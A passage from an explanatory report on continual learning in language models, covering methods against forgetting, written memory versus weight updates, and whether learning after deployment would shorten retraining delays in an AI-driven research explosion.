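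That fragility seems to conflict with the finding by O'Neill and colleagues that the first fact's training data made no clear difference. Both results may hold, because repetition caused the large fragility when it reshaped a skill the model already had. When the model learned a new procedure, repetition mainly slowed learning, and the result was fragile whichever training data the researchers used. Invented facts are more like the new procedure than the existing skill.

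Longer sequences need more rehearsal. Liu and colleagues tested rehearsal with In-Cell Learning on six tasks, drawing half of each update's material from earlier tasks. After five further updates, the model kept 84.8% of its recall of the first task, compared with 19.3% without rehearsal. Across all six tasks, however, it recalled only 31.0% of the facts, about half of what it could recall after training on everything at once. Without rehearsal, it recalled 12.6%.

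As a model learns more, a developer using replay has to keep all the old material and either use more computing to rehearse it or rehearse each part less often. Lin and colleagues regard this as the main weakness of replay, since today's models have already been through many rounds of training with different goals. A service that learned from its customers would also have to store their sessions for as long as it wanted to rehearse them.

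A model can write its own rehearsal material instead. In the toy experiment in *Forgetting in Language Models*, training on examples the model generated itself stopped the forgetting entirely. Developers already use this method on large models. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning Nemotron 3 Super, an open model, on a mixture of new data, part of the model's published training data, and text the model wrote before fine-tuning. Developers can generate text for the abilities they want to keep, such as chat or reasoning, but this protects only the abilities they think to include.

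### Restraining the weights

If a few weights matter most for an old skill, the training program can hold them in place. Elastic weight consolidation, a well-known method from 2017, adds a penalty to the loss:

*new loss + λ × sum over weights of [importance × (weight − old weight)²]*

The importance of a weight reflects how much the old tasks depend on it, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-weight example, both weights matter equally for task A. With an importance of 1 for each and *λ* = 1, training on B moves *w₁* from 1 to 2. The model then answers 3 to A and 2 to B. Both answers are wrong by 1, even though other weights would solve both tasks perfectly. The method also needs old data to work out which weights are important.

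Liu, Wan and colleagues give important weights smaller updates instead of adding a single penalty, and estimate importance by tracing how much each weight contributes to the model's next word. They report less forgetting than with earlier methods. O'Neill and colleagues found no clear benefit from a related idea, a penalty that pushed each new LoRA adapter to work in a different direction from the previous ones. The penalty reduced the overlap between adapters, but the final score on questions that required using the facts was 46.7%, against 44.4% without it. The adapters had barely overlapped to begin with, so this kind of interference can't have caused much of the forgetting.

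Training only an adapter, as LoRA does, limits the changes that training can make, but the model can still forget a lot. Lin and colleagues taught a model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence and then tested it on general knowledge with Natural Questions. Full fine-tuning cut its score by 89%, and LoRA cut it by 71%. Han, Song and Park (2026) found in *A Deafening Silence* that when they taught a model Korean, LoRA reduced forgetting by only 12%, and the model learned 27% less Korean than with full fine-tuning. A developer could instead keep a separate adapter for each task and leave the main weights unchanged, but then the system has to choose the right adapter for each request, and what it learns from one task can't help with another.

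### Updating only a few memory slots

Lin and colleagues at Meta and Berkeley got much better results by changing the model's design. They replaced one MLP in the middle of the network with a memory layer, a table of a million slots. Each token reads 128 of them, so any one piece of knowledge involves only a small part of the table. Their method, sparse memory fine-tuning, updates the slots that matter for the new text and freezes everything else.

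The hard part is choosing the slots. Some are busy all the time because they help with grammar or general knowledge, and changing them would do widespread damage. The program therefore scores each slot by

*share of the batch's reads × log[ / (background batches that read this slot + 1)]*

The background is 1,000 batches of ordinary pretraining text. If 999 of those batches read a slot, the logarithm is about 0.001, and the slot will almost certainly stay frozen. If only nine batches read it, the logarithm is 4.6. Search engines use the same formula to find words that are distinctive of a document.

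For the 1,000 trivia facts, the method updated the 500 highest-scoring slots at each step. The model learned the facts at least as well as with full fine-tuning or LoRA, and its score on Natural Questions fell by 11%. The model forgot more when the method picked slots by how often they were read for the new text, without comparing them to the background text. A poor choice of background text also caused more forgetting, because the method protects only the kinds of knowledge that the model uses on that text.

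The main drawback is that the model needs a memory layer, which Lin and colleagues built in during pretraining. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) instead adds memory layers to finished models and also reports little forgetting, while full fine-tuning badly damaged the same models' performance on school maths. So far, the method has succeeded only with facts. Lin and colleagues hope it will extend to skills such as coding, but a new skill may not fit neatly into a few hundred memory slots.

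### Letting the model teach itself

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, January 2026) introduced self-distillation fine-tuning, which focuses on skills. It resembles the on-policy distillation in the facts study. The teacher is the model with an expert's worked example in its prompt, and the student is the same model without the example. The student writes an answer, and the training program adjusts the student towards the probabilities the teacher would have given at each word.

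Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to copy the expert's answer, which may be in a style very different from its own. The teacher learns from the example but answers in roughly the model's usual way, so training has to change the model less. On a tool-use task, the teacher's outputs were about half as far from the original model's as those of a model fine-tuned on the examples (0.68 against 1.26 on a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions).

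Shenfeld and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B three skills separately and tested each result on six general benchmarks, on which the original model averaged 65.5%.

| Skill | New skill, ordinary fine-tuning | New skill, self-distillation | General average, ordinary fine-tuning | General average, self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 66.2% | 70.2% | 53.4% | 64.5% |
| Tool use | 63.2% | 70.6% | 56.0% | 65.4% |
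| Medical questions | 35.5% | 40.2% | 60.2% | 65.4% |

Some losses were larger than the averages. After ordinary fine-tuning on the science questions, the score on a test of following instructions fell from 74.3% to 35.3%. With self-distillation it fell to 66.8%, still a loss of 7.5 points. When the researchers taught one model all three skills in turn, it kept the earlier ones with self-distillation, but with ordinary fine-tuning each skill declined as soon as training moved on.

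The method takes about 2.5 times as much computing as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long, because the student has to write an answer to every training question. It also needs a model that learns well from examples in its prompt, and a version with 3 billion weights did worse with it than with ordinary fine-tuning. Students sometimes copied odd habits from the teacher, such as starting an answer with "Based on the text" when there was no text. The method worked poorly for larger changes of behaviour, such as teaching a model to reason step by step when it had never done so.

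Later evidence is less favourable. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced SDPO, a closely related method whose teacher sees feedback or a correct solution. It reported that SDPO gave a better overall trade-off between learning a new task and keeping old abilities than GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that rewards only the final result. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this claim on a sequence of four subjects: maths, science, tool use and coding. SDPO learned much faster at first, raising the score on competition maths from 32.7% to 56.4%, while GRPO reached 44.7%. By the end of the sequence, SDPO's maths score had dropped back to 34.4% and its tool-use score was 9.9%, far below where it started. One version of SDPO collapsed during the third subject and never recovered. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

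Wang and colleagues attribute the forgetting to SDPO training the model on every word, which teaches it quickly but also reinforces the teacher's mistakes and formatting quirks. In versions where the teacher is updated to follow the student, the teacher can pick up those quirks and pass them back more strongly. GRPO gives only one signal per answer, so it teaches more slowly but changes the weights much less. Averaging SDPO's new weights with the old ones and keeping only the strongest changes raised the score on logic puzzles from 74.5% to 79.4%, close to the original 81.6%, but lowered the maths score to 50.2%.

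Training on maths improved performance on very similar tasks and mostly did not harm performance on very different ones. The worst losses were on tasks in between, such as graduate-level science questions, so a developer who tested only the new skill and a few unrelated ones could easily miss them.

SDPO differs from Shenfeld and colleagues' method, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Still, a test on three skills with good examples is fairly easy, and in the facts study, models trained with on-policy distillation retained less than those given plain fine-tuning on varied examples. Training a model on its own answers seems to help, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will keep its old abilities.

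### Words that the new data never uses

In October 2026, Han and colleagues reported that a large share of forgetting came from the output embedding table. This table holds a list of numbers for each token in a language model's vocabulary, which the model compares with its internal state to work out how likely that token is to come next. The researchers trained models on Korean text, freezing one group of weights at a time. Freezing the part of the table with the smallest gradients, which mostly belongs to tokens that rarely appear in the new text, removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five set-ups, and the models learned Korean just as well.

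At every position in the training text, the gradient step makes the correct token more likely and all the others slightly less likely. A token that never appears in Korean text, such as a rare English word, is never the correct one, so every step pushes it down. Each push is tiny, but they all point in roughly the same direction. The optimiser, the part of the training program that turns gradients into weight changes, then makes them much larger. Most developers use Adam or a close relative, which calculates

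*step = learning rate × average gradient / (typical gradient size + ε)*

The division gives weights with small gradients about the same step size as weights with large ones. If the gradient for a rare word is steady at 0.00000003, the step is 75% of the learning rate with the usual *ε* of 0.00000001. Raising *ε* to 0.0001 shrinks the step to 0.03% of the learning rate.

The fix is to raise *ε* in this way for the output embeddings only. It needs one line of code and no old data or extra computing. In seven of eight set-ups, with models of 410 million to 12 billion weights, it removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting without reducing how much Korean the models learned. In the eighth, the smallest model collapsed at its best learning rate, with or without the fix. With six runs instead of three, the result for one model fell from 43.8% to 32.7%, so the lower end of the range is slightly too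 high.

After Qwen2.5-0.5B trained on Korean, its loss on English text and code rose by 0.63, which nearly halves the probability it gives to the correct next token on average. With the fix, the loss rose by 0.20, which lowers that probability by about 18%. Adding 1% replay to the fix removed 79.8% of the forgetting on the same model. The fix has to be applied during training, since attempts to repair the embeddings afterwards recovered less than 5%.

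The finding applies mainly when new data rarely uses much of the old vocabulary. Han and colleagues could rank maths, code and Korean data by how much forgetting each would cause, from token counts alone, before training. When they trained on English instructions, which use familiar words, most of the forgetting was outside this underused vocabulary, and the fix removed only 6% to 15% of the total. A coding assistant that learns from more coding sessions is probably closer to the English instructions case.

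### How far the tests go

The experiments cover very different numbers of updates, and the longest sequences involve the smallest models.

| Study | Updates in sequence | Weights in the model | What it measured besides the new material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dohare and colleagues | Thousands of image tasks | Small image networks | Ability to learn, not forgetting |
| Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues | Up to 384 blocks of text | Up to 314 million | Ability to learn, not forgetting |
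| Lin and colleagues | 1,000 facts | 1.3 billion | General knowledge, common sense and school maths |
| O'Neill and colleagues | 20 facts | 4 billion | Earlier facts and 100 general questions |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | 3 skills | 7 billion | Earlier skills and six general benchmarks |
| Han and colleagues | 1 body of text | Up to 12 billion | Mainly loss on old kinds of text |

None of these studies comes close to testing a model with a trillion weights through more than a thousand updates. Cursor has an easier task than most of the researchers because its updates stay within coding and use rewards for the model's own work, the approach that caused the least forgetting in Wang and colleagues' test. But its published results don't cover abilities outside coding. Further fine-tuning can also weaken safety training, which general benchmarks tend not to measure.

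Small losses can become large over many updates. If each update removed 0.1% of a skill and the losses compounded, the model would keep about 17% of that skill after 1,750 updates. At 0.01% per update, it would keep 84%. Nobody has shown that losses add up this steadily, and some abilities may recover when later data uses them again. But if losses did compound this way, a developer who compared each version only with the previous one would probably miss the decline. A 0.1% loss would lower a score of 80% by 0.08 points, while a 1,000-question test has a margin of error of about 2.5 points at that score.

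## Does learning on the job need new weights, or is written memory enough?

Because models forget so much when their weights change, it would help if they could learn without changing them. For example, a coding assistant could keep what it learns about a team's code in a memory file. Some researchers think notes, long context windows and retrieval (software that searches a store of documents and adds the relevant ones to the prompt) can do nearly everything people want from continual learning. Others think text can give a model information, but that a model can gain understanding only through changes to its weights.

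Prominent figures in AI disagree too. Transformer reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in June 2025, and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects that scaling up existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that the problem might be easier than it looked. He discussed it again on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026, in a segment titled "Is continual learning necessary?"

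### The case for notes

The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* makes a detailed case for written memory. After each task, the model writes a few short memories, such as "This company prefers me to communicate in German", which it will see at the start of every later task. It also saves detailed documentation to disk and opens it only when needed.

Suppose a model has a context window of a million tokens and needs half of it for a task. If it does ten tasks a day and each adds 1,000 tokens of memories, the other half fills up in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which can take over the memories and shorten them. If the memories grow by only 1,000 tokens a day, the space lasts 500 days.

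The essay argues that notes give a model the right information, while gains in intelligence come from the next model. It says people need lasting changes in the brain because their working memory holds only about ten items, whereas a model can keep several novels in context. It adds that a day or a month of one company's work is very little data to train on.

Models today often write poor notes because writing good ones requires them to work out which things they know only from the current session and predict what a fresh copy would do with a few words of advice. The essay suggests training this skill directly. The model would finish a task and write notes, and fresh copies would then use them on the same task, similar tasks and unrelated ones. The reward would depend on how well all the copies did, minus a penalty for long notes. The unrelated tasks would teach the model to ignore notes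 that don't apply. The essay only sketches this method and doesn't test it.

The 50-day estimate also leaves out the hardware memory needed to keep so much text in context. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) report in *Cartridges* that a Llama model with 70 billion weights needs 84 GB to hold the keys and values for 128,000 tokens. At that rate, 500,000 tokens of memories would need about 330 GB for each customer. Newer designs need less. A model could also move more of its notes into documentation, but then it would have to know when to look them up.

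### Can a model understand something it has only read?

In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) argues that notes can't replace learning, however much text fits in a model's context window. He says no set of notes would let a 15-year-old stand in for a 35-year-old expert, because the expert has spent 20 years acquiring new ways of thinking. As a test, he proposes training a model on text with every trace of linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. He predicts that the model could not answer tricky questions that go beyond the books.

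His reason is how a transformer processes text. Each token passes through a fixed stack of layers, and information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. The model has to understand matrices, then matrix multiplication, before it can understand eigenvectors. Working out each idea from the text uses up some layers, and the model may run out of layers before it reaches eigenvectors. For the next token, it starts again at the first layer with the same weights and the same book. By contrast, a student's brain changes as she reads the book over a month, so a sentence that meant nothing to her in the first week makes sense in the fourth.

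One reader replied that a model can work out part of an idea, write it down and feed the text back through its layers, so its reasoning can run for many more steps than it has layers. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations it can easily use. Byrnes answered that these notes just make the textbook longer. If no textbook could explain eigenvectors to the model in one pass through the layers, its own notes couldn't either. The reader still thought such an explanation might exist for a near-future model. An experiment could settle this, but Byrnes knew of nobody who had run it.

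Byrnes accepts that a lot of ordinary work doesn't require new weights. He thinks that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do an eight-hour programming task by recombining what they already knew. His critic similarly suggested that fields such as statistics and deep learning may already supply most of the concepts an AI researcher needs. The blog post *What are the real problems of continual learning?* adds that a mathematician might learn a new field more efficiently than a language model, but that language models seem to have produced new mathematical insights anyway.

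Byrnes also doesn't think today's weight updates would solve the problem. He doubts that a closed group of language models could invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights by self-distillation. He expects somebody will eventually invent a learning algorithm that can do it.

Some companies want to train on new information for more practical reasons. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Jessy Lin, a co-founder of the startup Engram, said that models are held back by difficulty "understanding new and evolving contexts", not by a lack of raw intelligence. Supporters of written notes would agree, but Engram describes its models as "always training".

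### Cartridges, a trained memory outside the weights

Eyuboglu and colleagues developed the cartridge, which is something between a memory file and a weight update. The keys and values that a model stores for a long document slow a server down. On one H100 chip, an 8-billion-weight Llama model generates tokens 77 times more slowly at 120,000 tokens of context than at 1,000. A cartridge is a much smaller set of keys and values, trained to stand in for the document while the model stays frozen. The server loads it before the user's question, as if the model had just read the text.

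To train a cartridge, the model first reads a chunk of the document, writes a question or request about it, and answers. The training program compares the next-token probabilities of two copies of the model, one with the chunk in its prompt and one with only the cartridge, and adjusts the cartridge until the two match. The researchers first tried training the cartridge to predict the document itself. The model learned to recite the text almost perfectly but not to answer other kinds of questions about it, much like the result of the repeated-statement training in the study by O'Neill and colleagues.

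Averaged across the benchmarks, cartridges matched the full text in the prompt while using 38.6 times less memory. One test was translation from Kalamang, a language with few speakers, using a 484,000-token textbook that was too long to fit in the model's context window. A cartridge made from the whole book scored 11.0 points higher, on a measure of overlap with correct translations, than the model did after reading the first 130,000 tokens. But it only matched the model reading a 60,000-token version that people had cut down to the relevant parts, so careful editing improved quality as much as training did. This isn't quite Byrnes's test, since learning from a grammar book mostly means attaching new words to familiar ideas.

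Eyuboglu and colleagues also found that cartridges did little damage to the model's other abilities. When they stored a document in a LoRA adapter instead, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 54.7% to 45.3% as the adapter grew from 0.15 to 1.06 GB. With cartridges of similar sizes, the score fell only to 54.3%. The researchers could also load cartridges for two companies' annual reports together and ask questions that needed both, with no further training.

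An operator can load, combine or delete cartridges like files, without changing the model's weights. But people can't read a cartridge, so they have to check it by asking the model questions. Training one takes about 30 minutes on eight H100 chips for a model with 8 billion weights. That makes sense for a codebase that people consult every day, but not for a single recent remark.

### Eight methods on one model

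*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), mostly by researchers at UC Berkeley, compares prompts, weight updates and cartridges using the same procedure. The researchers give Qwen3-8B several stages of new material in a fixed order, and after each stage they test it on all the stages.

| Method | What changes | How it learns |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | The prompt | Another model rewrites it, and the best-scoring version survives |
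| ACE | A written playbook | Edits add, keep or drop entries |
| SFT | All the weights | Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers |
| SDFT | All the weights | Fine-tuning that also pulls the model towards its previous version |
| GRPO | All the weights | Reinforcement learning on whether the final answer is right |
| SDPO | All the weights | Training to prefer its better answers to its worse ones |
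| Cartridges | A small trained memory | Self-quizzing, with a new cartridge at each stage |
| In-Place Test-Time Training | A few of the weights | Temporary updates while reading, after some extra training |

The first test covered tool use, then questions about company finances, then biology. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain when it rewrote the prompt for biology. SDFT was the only method that finished at or above its starting score in all three subjects. GEPA's loss comes partly from carrying a single prompt through every stage in the test. A real agent could keep its finance instructions in a separate skill file and load them for finance questions.

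The second test used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, and facts that stayed the same. GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, reaching 0.24 out of 1 in the last stage, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO did best among the methods that train all the weights, gaining 1.6 points on average and 6.2 in its best stage without getting worse on unchanged facts. But each stage had only 50 test questions on changed facts, so 6.2 points is about three questions.

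SDFT's score on unchanged facts halved in this test, from 0.30 to 0.15. However, many Wikipedia edits only change formatting, so the researchers built a cleaner version that kept real changes and gave partial credit. In that version, SDFT did not damage the unchanged facts, but it did not learn the changed ones either. GRPO and SDPO both reached about 0.22 on changed facts in the last stage, against 0.17 for the original model.

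None of these scores is good, and none of the eight methods could look up the current Wikipedia page, as a supporter of written memory would do. Retrieval is probably the better choice for facts that change, since the model in O'Neill and colleagues' study did far better with a fact in its prompt than with the same fact trained into its weights.

The third test asked whether a company's share price would rise or fall in the 30 days after it filed its annual report. The model trained on filings from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time. GRPO did worse on both past and future years because its reward was mostly noise. Suppose share prices rise after 55% of filings that contain a certain phrase. In nearly a quarter of batches of 32 such filings, more prices would fall than rise, and the update would push the model the wrong way. GEPA and ACE also did badly on future years.

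SDFT reached about 62% accuracy on future years, while cartridges stayed between 55% and 58% and the original model scored about 50%. Each year had only 50 test filings, so SDFT's last result could mean as few as 31 correct answers, when guessing would give 25.

The fourth test was closest to learning on the job. An agent worked in an imitation of Gmail on tasks where each step depended on the one before, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. An ACE playbook raised a 32-billion-weight model's success rate on three-step tasks from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-weight model on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised its rate from zero to 40.0%, but it succeeded on only 6.7% of ten-step tasks. The researchers tried the two methods on different models with different lessons, so we can't tell from this test which is better.

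*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* concludes that prompts alone are insufficient in most of these situations, which is too strong given that the tests were small and lacked a search tool. The weight-based methods may also have had too little training, since each stage used 500 examples once, in about 16 gradient steps. In the original SDFT and SDPO methods, a teacher with extra help in its prompt, such as a worked example or feedback, guides the training. The researchers adapted both, so the results are weak evidence about the originals. The GRPO result is more useful for a service like Cursor's, because it suggests that frequent updates depend on a reward that is right much more often than chance.

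### What the answer means for merging the loops

If notes are enough, the fast loop already does much of what people want from continual learning, in a form they can read. An agent can use today's lesson tomorrow, and its owner can open the file and correct it. The slow loop can stay separate and supply a better model every few months to take over the notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* points out that if the gap between releases shrank to a day or an hour, this arrangement would effectively be continual learning. At that pace, though, the developer would probably be updating existing weights and would face the same problem of forgetting.

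If notes are not enough, merging the loops requires weight updates that stay stable over thousands of rounds, which nobody has yet shown in a large general-purpose model. Combining notes with weight updates may be easier. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes a system that writes notes, retrieves them when needed and later trains them into its weights. It suggests that the main obstacles may be practical, such as the cost of updating weights often or separately for each user.

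Keeping the notes would also make it less disruptive to go back to an earlier checkpoint after a bad update. The older model could read them and keep working while the developer retried the update.

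## Would learning after deployment remove the wait for training runs?

Learning after deployment would probably remove the wait for new facts, skills and working habits, which updates to a running model can add. A new architecture, a larger network or a better pretraining method generally still needs a new run. How much that remaining wait matters depends on how fast the rest of AI research moves, so the most detailed analysis covers the extreme case in which AI systems do the research themselves.

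In what forecasters call a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI software, the better software makes them better researchers, and progress accelerates even though computing hardware barely grows. Training runs seem to limit this acceleration, because if every new model takes three months to train, it is hard to see how generations could follow each other any faster. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought examined this objection in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he calls a rough research note.

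### Six doublings instead of five

Davidson measures software progress in doublings. One doubling means that developers can train an equally capable model with half the computing. Once AI does all the research, each doubling also makes the researchers more productive, but the remaining ideas get harder to find. The balance depends on a number, *r*, which is how many software doublings come from each doubling of all the research effort so far. In the standard growth model he uses, the number of software doublings it takes for the pace of progress to double is

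*N = r / (r − 1)*

He very roughly estimates that *N* is 5, which corresponds to *r* = 1.25, though he thinks it could be as low as 2 or higher than 10. If *r* is 1 or less, progress doesn't accelerate.

Retraining adds a second step to each generation, and the cycle runs twice as fast only if both steps take half as long. Five software doublings halve the time for research, and one more halves the time for training. Developers usually use an efficiency gain to train a more capable model, but they can instead train an equally capable model with half the computing, and so in half the time. With retraining, the pace therefore doubles every six software doublings instead of every five.

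If software would double every *T* months at the starting pace, the time until the curve in the model becomes infinitely steep is

*total time = N × T / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 × N × T*

With a *T* of one month, that is about 7.2 months for *N* = 5 and 8.7 months for *N* = 6, which is 20% longer. Real software would reach some limit before infinity. The percentage increase is much larger in aggressive scenarios. If the pace doubled after every software doubling, retraining would raise *N* from 1 to 2 and the total from 1.4 months to 2.9.

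The result assumes that AI has already taken over all AI research and that research and training happen one after the other. In practice, a company keeps doing research while a model trains, which would reduce the delay. The result also assumes that developers can halve the training time by spreading the work over enough chips. If they can't, retraining could slow progress much more.

### Starting from a 100-day run

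The theory also assumes that training runs have been shrinking as research sped up. Davidson's spreadsheet model starts more abruptly, when developers have just spent 100 days and 10²⁹ arithmetic operations training the first AI that can fully automate AI research. In this scenario, software is doubling about every month, roughly ten times faster than when he wrote in 2025.

One version of the spreadsheet applies every improvement immediately. The other uses half the computing to find better algorithms and half to keep training the model. The table gives the months until software "goes to infinity".

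| *N* | No retraining | 100-day initial run | 30-day initial run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | – |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long after a 100-day run, and about twice as long after a 30-day run. The delay comes from the size of the first run. New training adds little to a model that already has 100 days of training behind it, until the algorithms have become much better. Davidson tracks this with effective training computing, which counts each operation as worth more when the algorithms are more efficient. In his table it reaches 1.6 times the starting amount after 60 days, 2.5 times after 100 and 13 times after 200. (His text says 100 times after 200 days, which doesn't match the table.)

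The 20% and the threefold delay therefore apply to different scenarios. Retraining seriously slows progress if automation arrives suddenly, while training runs are still long. If automation arrives gradually, companies have time and good reason to shorten their runs. So far, its arrival looks gradual. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, well short of the tenfold speed-up at which the spreadsheet begins.

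### The slow case already continues one model

Even in the slower version of the spreadsheet, new training adds to what the model already has, so the company is in effect training one model forever. This is already a form of continued learning, although the model learns from whatever its developers give it, not necessarily from its users. Davidson mentions that Ege Erdil, another AI forecaster, made a version in which developers must train each new model from scratch.

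Davidson imagines a computing cluster that performs 10²⁷ operations a day, half of them for training. Suppose the algorithms have become four times as efficient since the first run. Training a new model from scratch would then take 2.5 × 10²⁸ operations, or 50 days, just to roughly match the old one. Continuing to train the old model for those 50 days would instead add as much effective training as the whole first run, doubling the total.

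So 16 months may be too short for a company that has to start over each time. But continuing to train the old model relies on the strong assumption that a better algorithm helps an old network as much as a new one. The old network must also remain able to learn, which the experiments on loss of plasticity give some reason to doubt.

### Which gains can a running model absorb?

Weights work only in the network developers trained them for. A new architecture may have no place for them, or may use them in a different calculation. Some improvements are therefore much easier than others to add to a deployed model.

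| Improvement | Can a running model take it up? |
|---|---|
| Better prompts, tools, chip code or compression | Yes, usually without any training |
| Facts about a company, a codebase or recent events | Largely, though looking them up is often more reliable |
| Skills and working habits | Largely, through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning with good feedback |
| Better pretraining data | Partly, through weeks of further pretraining |
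| A larger network | Generally no |
| A new architecture | Generally no, apart from small additions |

The history of language models has examples of the last kind. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* says that replacing LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time, with transformers in 2017–2018 made a huge difference, which grows with scale. It also describes a mistake the field corrected in 2022, when developers learned that they had been balancing model size and the amount of training data wrongly. Learning after deployment could not have turned an LSTM into a transformer. Some continual learning methods, such as TTT-E2E, also need their own pretraining run.

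Some researchers have added memory layers or test-time training to finished models, with some further training. A new network can also learn from an old one by training on its outputs, which passes on much of what the old one learned. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, smaller companies can effectively multiply their computing power several times over this way. This reduces the computing needed for the next training run, but the new network still has to be trained.

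### What recent progress consisted of

How much of the wait would disappear depends on which kind of improvement has been driving progress, a question that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, partly answers in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the forum user backslashN noted Anthropic's clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning. Someone pointed out in reply that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

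That is less than a thousandth of the run in Davidson's spreadsheet. His imaginary cluster could finish it in under three hours if the work could be spread across all its chips. Real clusters are much smaller, but the comparison shows that better algorithms can shorten the wait without continual learning.

However, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines "algorithmic progress" broadly, as reducing the training compute needed for a given level of capability through better algorithms or better data. So we can't tell from Kaplan's statement alone how much of this progress a running model could absorb.

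Pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later, so if two models have the same loss but different abilities, the difference probably comes from later training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI, Anthropic's index of capabilities. The gap was bigger between OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3, which had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than o3 but scored only 137.

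Reinforcement learning updates existing weights, so in principle a deployed model could make gains like these. They are the best evidence that continual learning could replace part of the slow training cycle. But developers achieved these gains in their own training environments, with rewards they controlled, and then tested the result. Models that learn from customers get noisier feedback, and Cursor's published gains from its five-hour cycle were modest.

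Pretraining has kept improving too. According to Radar Digital, METR estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Measures of capability haven't accelerated as much, and researchers disagree about why.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the sources of earlier pretraining gains. They took a public model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the computing needed for a given score 12-fold, and better model recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it about 44-fold, and data accounted for roughly two thirds of that on a logarithmic scale.

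A developer can bring some of the data gains to a deployed model by continuing its pretraining on better text. But the 12-fold saving applies to a model trained on the better text from the beginning. An existing model was already trained on older text, so only the new steps benefit. The 12-fold figure also comes from an experiment that used about a ten-millionth as many operations as a 10²⁶-operation run. Patel and Han suspect that large models need careful filtering less than small ones do, and that the main value of better model recipes was to make larger runs possible, a gain that almost by definition requires a new run.

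Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, partly thanks to AI. Some of these might work on existing models, but if any is as fundamental as the transformer, companies that want to use it will have to train new models. Even Cursor has been training a new model from scratch.

### Could many copies pool what they learn?

In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Dwarkesh Patel argues that an AI able to learn on the job would have an advantage over any human worker, because companies could run many copies of it in different jobs and combine what the copies learn. A single AI would in effect be learning every job in the economy. Patel thinks such a system might quickly become a superintelligence without further algorithmic progress. New training runs would then matter much less, because the AI would improve through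 use.

Pooling is harder than it sounds because updates to weights don't always add up. They do in one case of the two-weight model that illustrated forgetting, *answer = w₁ × first input + w₂ × second input*. Both weights start at 1, and two copies learn different jobs. In the first copy's job, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the right answer is 3, so training raises *w₁* to 3. In the second copy's job, the inputs are 0 and 1 and the right answer is −1, so training lowers *w₂* to −1. Adding both changes to the original weights gives 3 and −1, which produce the right answer in both jobs.

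Now suppose the second copy's job has inputs of 1 and 1 and a right answer of 4. Training raises both of its weights to 2. Adding the two copies' changes gives weights of 4 and 2, which produce 4 on the first job instead of 3, and 6 on the second instead of 4. Weights of 3 and 1 would give the right answer on both jobs, and training one model on both copies' experience would produce those weights. Pooling the experience is therefore safer than pooling the weights, and Cursor does this when it trains a single model on all its users' sessions. But somebody then has to collect all the data in one place and keep running a large training program.

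The K2 Team's merger of five specialised copies is some evidence that merging weights can work, though the merged model still needed fine-tuning. Those five copies, trained side by side by one team, also differ greatly from thousands of copies that have spent months in different workplaces. The facts study by O'Neill and colleagues is less encouraging because the model forgot earlier facts even though the merged updates barely overlapped.

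Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a different problem in his reply to Patel's essay. Learning efficiently from little data might take a lot of computing, in which case pooling wouldn't lead to superintelligence so quickly. But he also argued that if AI could learn as efficiently as the best humans with a similar amount of computing, existing hardware would be enough for vastly superhuman systems. He estimated that a human brain does perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and he expected training runs to use 10²⁷ soon, which is more than 3,000 times as many.

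### Would there be enough to learn from?

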